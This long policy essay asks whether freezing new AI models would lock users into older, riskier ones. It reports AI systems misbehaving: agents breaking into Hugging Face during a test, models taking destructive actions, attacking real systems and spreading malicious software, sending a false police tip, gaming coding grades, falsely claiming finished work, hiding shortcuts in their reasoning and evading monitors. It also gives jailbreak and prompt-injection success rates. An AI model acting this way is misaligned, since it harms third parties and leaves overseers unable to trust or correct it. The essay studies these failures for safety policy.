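The July attack was more serious than Amazon's jailbreak because it had a victim. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

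The federal government did not respond with an order like the one in June. Companies kept releasing new models, including Claude Opus 5 in late July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the document. Companies and the public therefore couldn't check what the tests involved or whether they also covered models already on sale.

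On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed an accord at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company's main promises were to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

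In October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. At a meeting in early December, it agreed dates with the six companies. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form a safety team, hire its auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies' promises are still voluntary.

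The accord does not restrict new models. If auditors check a company's controls as a whole, their work could improve its old models too. But the accord does not legally require a company to fix a problem it finds in an old model.

Courts could do more. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Because such a lawsuit concerns harm that has already happened, it gives a company a reason to fix any dangerous system, old or new. This comes close to making companies equally liable for old and new models, which would avoid favouring the old ones, but a judgment could take years.

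The November midterm elections then gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. The newsletter Transformer wrote that this made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. It also wrote that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. By early December, five months after the attack, the federal government had imposed no binding limit on new models in response. Some states had passed AI safety laws, but these mostly required developers to report incidents and publish their safety plans.

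Officials therefore responded more harshly to a jailbreak with no known victim than to an actual attack, possibly because the June alarm involved a product already on sale, which the government could withdraw with an export order. The agents in July were part of a test, so withdrawing a product would not have stopped them. The government's quarrel with Anthropic and its fear of China may also have contributed. The response to a future accident could again depend on which company was responsible and what powers officials had ready, as well as on how many people were hurt.

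### Polls and votes against data centres

An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A campaign called Team Human is demanding an international agreement to slow it down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still use it every day. That person could easily support a ban on new models but object to losing the current ones, the combination most likely to cause lock-in. To find out how common this view is, pollsters would have to ask about old and new models separately, and ask again after an accident.

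The clearest votes so far have been on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about them, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so the results are weak evidence of how much people fear AI accidents.

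Even so, these votes could slow new models while old ones keep running. Developers use data centres to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. A local ban on construction usually doesn't affect finished data centres, so the models in them can stay in service. The American air pollution rules similarly treated old power plants more leniently than new ones.

Suppose a company uses 60% of its computing power to serve customers and 40% for training and research. If demand grows by a fifth and the company can't add capacity, serving customers will take 72%. The company must then cut training and research to 28% or turn some customers away. Serving customers brings in money immediately, so the company may cut training first.

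A shortage of computing capacity can also lead developers to retire older models sooner, because newer models are often more efficient. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model in that family, performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, though a lower price doesn't necessarily mean that it needs less computing.

Developers can also build data centres elsewhere. Rugaber and colleagues describe the opposition to data centres as grassroots and bipartisan, but companies are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. A few dozen local votes are unlikely to hold back new models much unless many more places follow.

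### Would a larger accident bring a lasting freeze?

People who expect a lasting freeze often cite nuclear power, since the United States issued no permits for new reactors between 1979 and 2012. AI Impacts blames a regulatory ratchet, meaning rules that keep getting stricter until nobody can afford to build. It thinks the same could happen to AI, and that this wouldn't require a world government or a police state. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a lot of expensive hardware, so regulators would have only a few firms to watch. AI Impacts also gives the examples of research on cooling the planet artificially, which scientists and activists have largely prevented, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which have become rare.

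AI Impacts also notes that AI differs in important ways, because people can do AI research remotely and send a finished model anywhere as a file, and whoever adopts powerful AI might gain a large economic advantage. The reactor comparison has another weakness, which is that American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. AI companies have far more customers than a few years ago, so a freeze would have to stop a growing business.

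The usual counterexample is COVID-19. The pandemic killed millions of people, and some scientists suspect that the virus escaped from a laboratory, yet governments did not impose a general ban on risky virus research. An AI accident might not lead to a freeze on research either.

The pseudonymous writer lc (2022) rejects this comparison in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*. Most people saw the pandemic as a natural disaster and never agreed that a laboratory was to blame, whereas they knew whose reactor had failed at Three Mile Island. If a large technology company's AI product killed many people, lc expects that the public would blame the company and Congress would create a regulator like the FDA. The regulator would probably screen new models before release, so the danger of lock-in would depend on whether it also reviewed old ones.

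The distinction between natural and man-made disasters seems important, but Donald Hobson pointed out in the discussion below the essay that the cause of an AI disaster might itself be unclear. If a nuclear warhead exploded, experts might argue for a year about whether to blame an AI, human hackers or poor security, and by then the public might have lost interest. Another commenter, Bucky, thought that only a large disaster would bring strong rules, and that small ones were more likely. Rob Bensinger thought nobody could know whether a disaster would slow AI down or speed it up, and objected that the essay's title was too confident.

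Virus research is also a less clear counterexample than it seems, because the US government did restrict it. In October 2014, after several small accidents in its laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017. In May 2025, more than five years after the COVID-19 pandemic began, Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous research of this kind until they had a new policy. Both pauses applied to federal funding and did not ban all such work.

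The events of July 2026 support Bucky's view. Everyone knew which company's models had attacked Hugging Face, so the cause was clear enough to fit lc's scenario, but no freeze followed. However, the damage was small, and lc was writing about mass deaths.

Competition with China would make a long American freeze harder to keep up. While Fable 5 was offline, Sacks praised the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and said that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down". Nuclear power never created the same pressure, because American utilities could not download a foreign reactor as companies can download a foreign AI model. A freeze lasting years would probably need many deaths, a clear culprit and some agreement with China. A restriction of weeks or months after a deadly accident seems much more likely, because officials have already shown they can impose one in a day.

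If a long freeze did happen, it would probably stop new models more effectively than it would remove old ones. AI Impacts argues that governments can prevent a technology's invention much more easily than its spread, because others can copy it once it exists. Developers have already released today's models, and many people have copies of the open ones.

Lock-in could also develop without a formal freeze. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months and, after several small alarms, the government holds each one for the full 30 days in the June executive order. The developer's customers would spend 120 days a year on a model whose replacement was finished, compared with the 18 days caused by the order against Fable 5. No single delay would look like a ban, so there might be little pressure to end the delays.

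## Safety tests: whether newer AI models are safer than the ones they replace

Keeping customers on an outdated model for 120 days a year does harm only if its replacement is safer. For some dangers, the replacement usually is safer. Anthropic's recent models lie about their work less often than those from early 2026, and testers need much longer to get past the best safeguards. But recent models can do far more damage, and some releases have behaved worse than the one before.

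The most detailed comparisons come from Anthropic, which publishes a safety report called a system card with each model and often runs the same tests on several of its models. Other developers' models may not follow the same pattern.

### Misbehaviour

Anthropic's broadest test is an automated audit in which one AI model investigates another. The investigator invents a situation, plays the user and often makes up the results of the tools that the tested model uses. It may offer a chance to cheat, ask for help with a fraud, or assign ordinary work. A separate model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports about 4,100 sessions on each model compared.

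By this measure, progress in 2026 was uneven. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, better than the earlier Claude models in the comparison, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of the model's system card. Mythos 5, released in June, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's assessment (2026). Anthropic reported that Opus 5, released in July, had the best scores up to that point. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5, though better than Mythos 5.

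The overall score combines different kinds of faults. Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to help a user do harm and to accept a claim of permission without proof. However, it was less likely to ignore an explicit restriction or to falsely claim that it had finished a job.

Some narrower tests found larger improvements. The table gives the share of test runs or training tasks in which each fault occurred.

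| Fault | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | 25.0% (Opus 4.5) | 0.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| False account of its own work | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Cheating that earned credit on coding tasks | 0.12% to 0.44% (models from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |

The figures for destructive actions come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card. They are 31 times lower for a model released about five months later. The other figures come from the September system card. Anthropic measured them during training, so they don't show how often customers would see the same faults. Attempts to cheat were far more common than successes. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, Anthropic's monitoring flagged attempts in 20% to 28% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate.

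Newer Claude models showed no improvement in one test, in which Anthropic gave them computer tasks that began at a login screen but did not give them a password. Every Claude model it tested tried to guess the login details in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic in about 20% of them. Some of the training tasks had accidentally rewarded this. Anthropic had checked those tasks with older models, which weren't capable enough to find some of the loopholes. A more capable model can therefore learn bad habits from training that was harmless for its predecessor.

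The best-known improvement concerns blackmail. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of some fictional scenarios, The Jerusalem Post reported. Anthropic now says it has completely removed this behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a developer can train its models to avoid a well-known fault, so this is weaker evidence than an improvement on a test the developer had not seen. In July 2026, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog described other misconduct by AI agents, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program.

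Hospitals would probably care more about ordinary mistakes than about blackmail. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5 because it declined to answer less often. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Both models did better than all other Claude models.

### Incidents that reached real systems

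On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was using it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described the case and had a form for tips. Haiku wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

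The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

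In this case, an older model made something up during routine work, which is the kind of failure that lock-in could prolong. But the instructions were partly to blame, and a single case can't show that a newer model would have done better. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that this incident and several similar ones had minimal impact and were much less serious than what its models had done in cybersecurity tests.

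The worst of those cases involved Mythos 5, a much newer model. Anthropic had given it an exercise to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database.

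Older models had caused similar incidents. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. The serious incidents therefore don't show that either older or newer models are consistently safer.

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, ran several models through it, and reported the results in September. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This is one of the best comparisons available, because all three models faced the same situation, which Anthropic copied from a real failure.

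This evidence still has two weaknesses. First, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might not have taken them in a real one. Second, Mythos 5 was unusually bad, which makes its successors look better by comparison. The older Opus 4.7 was safer than Mythos 5 in one respect. When researchers replayed Mythos 5's attack with added hints that nobody had authorised it, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 mostly carried on until the evidence that its targets were real became unmistakable.

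### Resistance to misuse

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its staff try to find universal jailbreaks and record how long this takes. Over several generations of models, the time rose from minutes to several hours, which UKTN (2025) describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

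This is good evidence that safeguards have improved, and it comes from a government body that doesn't sell models. But the testers eventually got past the safeguards of every system. A determined criminal could easily spend several hours looking for a jailbreak, and once someone has found one, other people can copy it in minutes.

The improvement is also uneven. The UK government noted that protection still varied between companies, and it can vary within a single model too. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that testers needed about five hours to get a model's help with a narrow set of biological dangers, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gains to the effort and money that companies put into safeguards rather than to the models' greater abilities. If so, a newer model isn't necessarily harder to misuse,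 and a cheap one from a company that spends little on safeguards could easily be less safe than a careful company's old one.

Anthropic's September results fit this. The company found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and it had made similar claims about Fable 5's safeguards in June. But when testers removed the outer filters and simply asked for harmful help in one message, the underlying model responded badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

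AI agents also face prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow. Anthropic made 2,800 attempts to hijack each model this way while it operated a computer. The attacks succeeded 2.50% of the time against Fable 5 and 0.07% against Fable 5.1, which was released less than three months later. Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5.1.

A second test, in which the models used a web browser, gave direct evidence about an older model. Of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1, 29 succeeded. Anthropic's system passes requests that look like hacking to the older Opus 4.8, which handled only 11% of the attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. About one in six attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with about one in 115 when Fable 5.1 handled everything itself.

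This probably exaggerates the difference between the two. The requests that Opus 4.8 received may have contained the most dangerous attacks, and Anthropic had developed the attacks by trying them on Opus 4.7, a close relative of Opus 4.8. Even so, Opus 4.8 seems to have been easier to hijack than Anthropic's later models, and many Claude customers would have used it while Fable 5 was unavailable in June.

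Safeguards outside the model mattered more than the model's age. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One succeeded against Fable 5, after the system had passed the work to Opus 4.8. Such safeguards might also protect an older model.

### The damage a model could do

Newer models are generally more dangerous in this sense. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* cites AISI figures showing that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025.

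By May 2026, AISI was using much harder tests, including cyber ranges, which are practice networks that an attacker has to break into step by step. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that an updated version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's two ranges in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

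Developers have some control over how well their models can hack. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically on hacking, according to Quartz (2026). Opus 5 still found software flaws about as often as Mythos 5 (79.4% against 80%) because its general abilities had improved, but it turned flaws into working attacks in only four challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. A later model can therefore be less dangerous than an earlier one if its developer holds back particular skills. Anthropic did not do this with its next model, Mythos 5.1, which matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's hacking tests.

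Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher. Thresholds like these are too coarse to compare most models, because two models can fall into the same band even if one would be much more helpful to a terrorist.

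### Why fewer failures can still mean more harm

People give capable models longer jobs, access to more systems and less supervision. Total harm depends on all of these:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{number of tasks} \times \text{failure rate} \times \text{damage per failure}$$

Suppose an old model does a million tasks a month. It fails badly in 10 of them, and each failure costs $1,000, so the harm is $10,000 a month. A new model fails badly in only two tasks per million, but each failure costs $4,000 because the model works for hours before anyone checks it. If it took over the same million tasks, the harm would fall to $8,000 a month. But it is so useful that businesses also give it two million tasks that they used to do themselves or not at all. It then does three million tasks a month, and the total harm is $24,000.

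In this invented example, the new model narrowly passes the second test. A freeze would keep the first million tasks on the old model and cause $2,000 of extra harm a month. It would also prevent $16,000 of harm from the additional tasks, but businesses would lose the value of those tasks.

Anthropic described much the same problem when it released Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, another summary of the system card, says the company called it the best-aligned model it had released "by a significant margin", but said it probably also posed "the greatest alignment-related risk". Anthropic explained in its risk report that the model was much more capable than earlier ones, that people let it work more independently, and that its skills made it better at working around restrictions.

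The July and October disclosures show the difference in scale. Haiku 4.5 filled in one form, while the runs in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there were many more chances for one bad decision to lead to another.

In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behaviour could cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It did so because the incidents had made it less certain of its earlier judgement, not because Mythos 5.1 had behaved worse than Mythos 5.

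### What weakens the comparisons

Developers keep changing their tests. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic added measures of whether a model tries to escape from its test environment. This improved the audit, but a score from April no longer means quite the same as one from September. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models that went through the same version of the audit.

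That would matter less if developers ran each new test on all their old models, but they seldom include much older ones. The September audit compared Mythos 5.1 mainly with models from June and July. A business still using a model from 2025 can learn little from it about whether upgrading would make its work safer.

An old model can look safe just because it came out before anyone knew what to test for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better than all current models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This is worrying because developers read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

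Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mythos Preview showed signs of this about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, although *Automated Behavioral Audit* attributes much of the increase to how Mythos Preview worded its refusals. If newer models recognise tests more often and behave better when they do, the tests will exaggerate their improvement. In the hacking exercises, suspecting a test may have made the models behave worse, since they justified attacks on the grounds that they were in a simulation.

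The most consequential test results come from companies that want to sell the models. Anthropic publishes a lot that is unflattering, including the regressions in Mythos 5.1, so its figures are probably honest, but its testers can still miss problems. The company admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. AISI separately found that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges. The September system card also says an outside partner found that Fable 5.1 had read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. The partner fixed the weakness before testing Opus 5, so nobody knows whether that model would have behaved better.

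Training can also hide misbehaviour without reducing it. Google gave an example in October 2026. During a small training run for a model it did not release, the company accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

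According to a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had greatly improved, but features of its answers that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

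Several of Anthropic's tests measure what a model did, such as whether it destroyed data. A model can't improve its score on those tests just by keeping quiet, so Google's example doesn't show that Anthropic's improvements aren't real. But Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing a secret side task without detection and at controlling its written reasoning. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A future model could seem better behaved partly because it was better at avoiding detection.

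### How the answer depends on the timing of a freeze

For misbehaviour, the second test is probably met over a year or more, at least for Anthropic's models. Opus 4.5 failed the destructive-action test in a quarter of runs, while Mythos Preview failed it in fewer than one in a hundred, and no weakness in the tests seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

The effect on safety of a freeze lasting a few months depends on which model is newest when it begins. If the government had stopped all new releases in mid-June 2026 and left Mythos 5 in use, it would have kept the model with the 80% rate in the rebuilt hacking exercise and held back successors with rates of about 30%. A freeze in August would have kept Opus 5 in use instead. The next model, Mythos 5.1, did slightly worse in the audit, so delaying it by two months might have made misbehaviour a little less common.

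Newer models are usually also harder to misuse, but mainly for the dangers that their developers have spent money on preventing, such as biological weapons. A few minutes' work may still be enough to misuse them for many other harms. New models mostly fail the second test, which concerns the damage they could do.

There is less evidence for other companies. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These findings alone don't show whether Argon behaves better than earlier Gemini models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which is a reason not to assume that its newest models are its safest.

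Before holding back a particular model, a regulator could have outside testers run the same tests on that model and on the one customers would otherwise keep using, each with the safeguards customers would get. The regulator would then not have to rely on general trends.

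## How long older AI models stay in use, and whether they can be repaired

If an old model is riskier than its replacement, the extra risk matters only while people still use the old one. Developers normally shut down a hosted model one to three years after its release, and most users seem to stop using it before then. A freeze on new models would probably keep old ones in use much longer, because developers retire them mainly to make room for new ones. People can run copies of open models for as long as they want, with or without a freeze.

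### The working life of a hosted model

Hosted AI models rarely stay available for three years, while most American reactors have permission to run for 60 and the average American car is about 13 years old. The table shows the time from a model's release until its developer stops, or plans to stop, selling access to businesses that build products on it. The Claude dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The other dates come from endoflife.date, a website that tracks when products lose support, and from the OpenAI Developer Community forum, including the thread *Clarification needed*.

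| Model | Released | Shutdown | Working life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |

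Anthropic has been retiring Claude models sooner after release. The three it released in early 2024 lasted 17 to 25 months, while the 2025 models it has retired or scheduled for retirement last 12 to 14 months.

Other companies that sell access to a model can drop it earlier or later than its developer does. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would drop Opus 4.6 from Copilot, its coding assistant, for most customers on 1 September, although Anthropic will keep the model until at least February 2027. Microsoft planned, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026), to offer GPT-5 on its own cloud until 5 February 2027, which is eight weeks after OpenAI's date for dropping it.

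These schedules are a poor guide to what would happen in a freeze. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases, and a company with no new releases would not need that capacity. The dates it publishes for current models are also only the earliest it might retire them. Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, passed its earliest date in October 2026 and is still available, although Anthropic already sells a successor.

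A retired model may return to use. Anthropic keeps the weights of its past models and hopes to make them publicly available again one day. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company says it withdraws models because of cost and complexity, and acknowledges that retirement has drawbacks for researchers and for users who value a particular model.

### Why some people stay with an old model

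In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when GPT-4o handled 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), a blog post relaying OpenAI's announcement. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, that share could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

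Some of them had become attached to the way GPT-4o talked. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, thought its training had made it prone to flatter users, mirror their emotions and reinforce their delusions, and saw the campaign to save it as evidence of the problem. If Terre is right, people wanted to keep the model because of the trait that made it unsafe, and a newer model without that trait would have trouble winning them over. But OpenAI did eventually remove GPT-4o, and few users were still choosing it by then.

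Businesses have more practical reasons to stay with an older model. Switching means testing their products again, and some also have to rewrite code. Many programs set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, but recent Claude models return an error if a program changes this setting from its default. In *Clarification needed*, a developer who had to leave GPT-5 mini asked whether OpenAI would offer another replacement in the same price range.

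Price also keeps people on older models when newer ones are available. In the spending breakdown that Willison reproduced, Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model from February 2026, accounted for 8.3% of what businesses spent on Claude in July, about the same as Fable 5.

The best evidence on how individual users switch between models comes from public code on GitHub. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before its withdrawal in June. Anthropic's coding tool can label each pull request (a proposed code change) with the model that helped write it. Before the withdrawal, 82.3% of these developers' labelled pull requests named Fable 5. During the withdrawal, 74.6% named the older Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% named it.

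Most of these developers therefore fell back on an older model from the same company, as the lock-in argument predicts. Many then stayed there by choice, and on Hua's measures they lost little. Hua compared the developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who never did, and estimated that access to it raised the share of pull requests merged (accepted into a project) within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), which is within the range of chance. Across five other Claude upgrades in 2026, the share fell by 0.9 points, also within the range of chance.

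This doesn't show that the newer models were no better. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, so the rate had little room to rise, and in a sample of 2,019, the same developer had opened and merged 95%. Automated checks are more informative because a developer can't pass them just by approving the work. After an upgrade, the share of pull requests with a failed check rose by 0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Newer models may have been doing harder work, but there is no sign in Hua's data that upgrading made everyday coding errors less common.

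### Why nobody can recall an open model

A carmaker can write to registered owners and repair a dangerous fault, but the developer of an open model usually doesn't know who has a copy. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the developer can neither withdraw access to the model nor monitor how people use it.

The paper's example is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released openly in August 2025. On a test of practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. If OpenAI had later decided that the model was too dangerous, it could have stopped distributing it but could not have taken back copies already downloaded.

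Repairs have the same limitation, because a developer fixes an open model by publishing a new file, which helps only the people who install it. A criminal can keep the old version, or retrain the new one to remove its safeguards. Many honest users run modified versions instead of the original. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face figures, reports more than 170,000 modified models built on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba repaired Qwen, the maker of each modified model would have to rebuild it on the new version.

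Old open models remain popular. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that no model released in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded between January and August. According to AI World, people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, more than 500 million times in one year.

However, these figures overstate how much serious work old open models do. Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, so a program that fetches the same model every night adds a download each time. Very small models, with fewer than a billion parameters, account for 83% of all downloads to date, and most of these models can do little harm. Developers who want the strongest open model switch quickly. In June, they left GLM-5.1 within days of its successor's release.

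### How close open models are to the frontier

The best open models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. The estimates below come from the Hugging Face figures, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| What the estimate compares | How far open models trail, in months |
|---|---|
| Overall ranking (凤凰网) | 2 to 5 |
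| Length of tasks that models can complete (Mozilla) | About 4.4 |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | 4 to 7 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models have been catching up at hacking. They remain much weaker in some other areas. On a test of scientific computing work, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most other open models scored below 10%.

Chinese companies make most of the leading open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. According to a spring report cited by 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face.

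OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so it is not typical of the market. Ramp's records of business spending, reported in August by Fortune (2026), show that OpenAI and Anthropic still dominate. Only 6.1% of the businesses that bought AI in July paid for a platform that gives access to open models, up from 4.5% in January. That figure would not include companies that run open models on their own computers.

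### Would a freeze push people towards open models?

American companies were moving to Chinese models well before the June withdrawal. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The share reached 57% in one week in July, according to Fortune (2026). Price is the obvious explanation. A million tokens of output cost $50 from Fable 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its staff to Chinese models.

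The trend was already strong, so it is hard to tell how many people switched because of the withdrawal. According to figures in *Quantitative Analysis*, Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell by about 5% between the launch week and the end of June, while total traffic grew. The developers Hua studied mostly switched to Opus 4.8, but the labelled pull requests would not show anyone who gave up Claude completely. The evidence suggests that a short withdrawal sends most users to an older model from the same company and perhaps a few to open models.

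A long freeze would probably push more customers away from old American models. In June, Opus 4.8 was still one of the best models available, and customers could hope that Fable 5 would soon return. But if the United States froze its closed models for a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, the best open models would match the frozen ones within two to seven months and then overtake them. Quality would then no longer be a reason to stay with an old American model.

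Open models may also prevent a national freeze from holding, because anyone can improve them without the company that released them. Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Other American companies could do the same during a freeze unless the law also covered modified open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had recently considered banning open models and decided against it, though legislators might decide differently after a deadly accident.

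However, Chinese developers might not keep up their pace. Gordon notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have accused them of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, they might catch up with frozen American models and then slow down. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) adds that China could restrict its companies' future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

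Open models are also harder to deploy. In a survey for Mozilla, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into production than closed ones. They complained most about the cost of computers, followed by security and compliance. A hospital without its own AI engineers might well keep an outdated hosted model rather than try to run a better open one.

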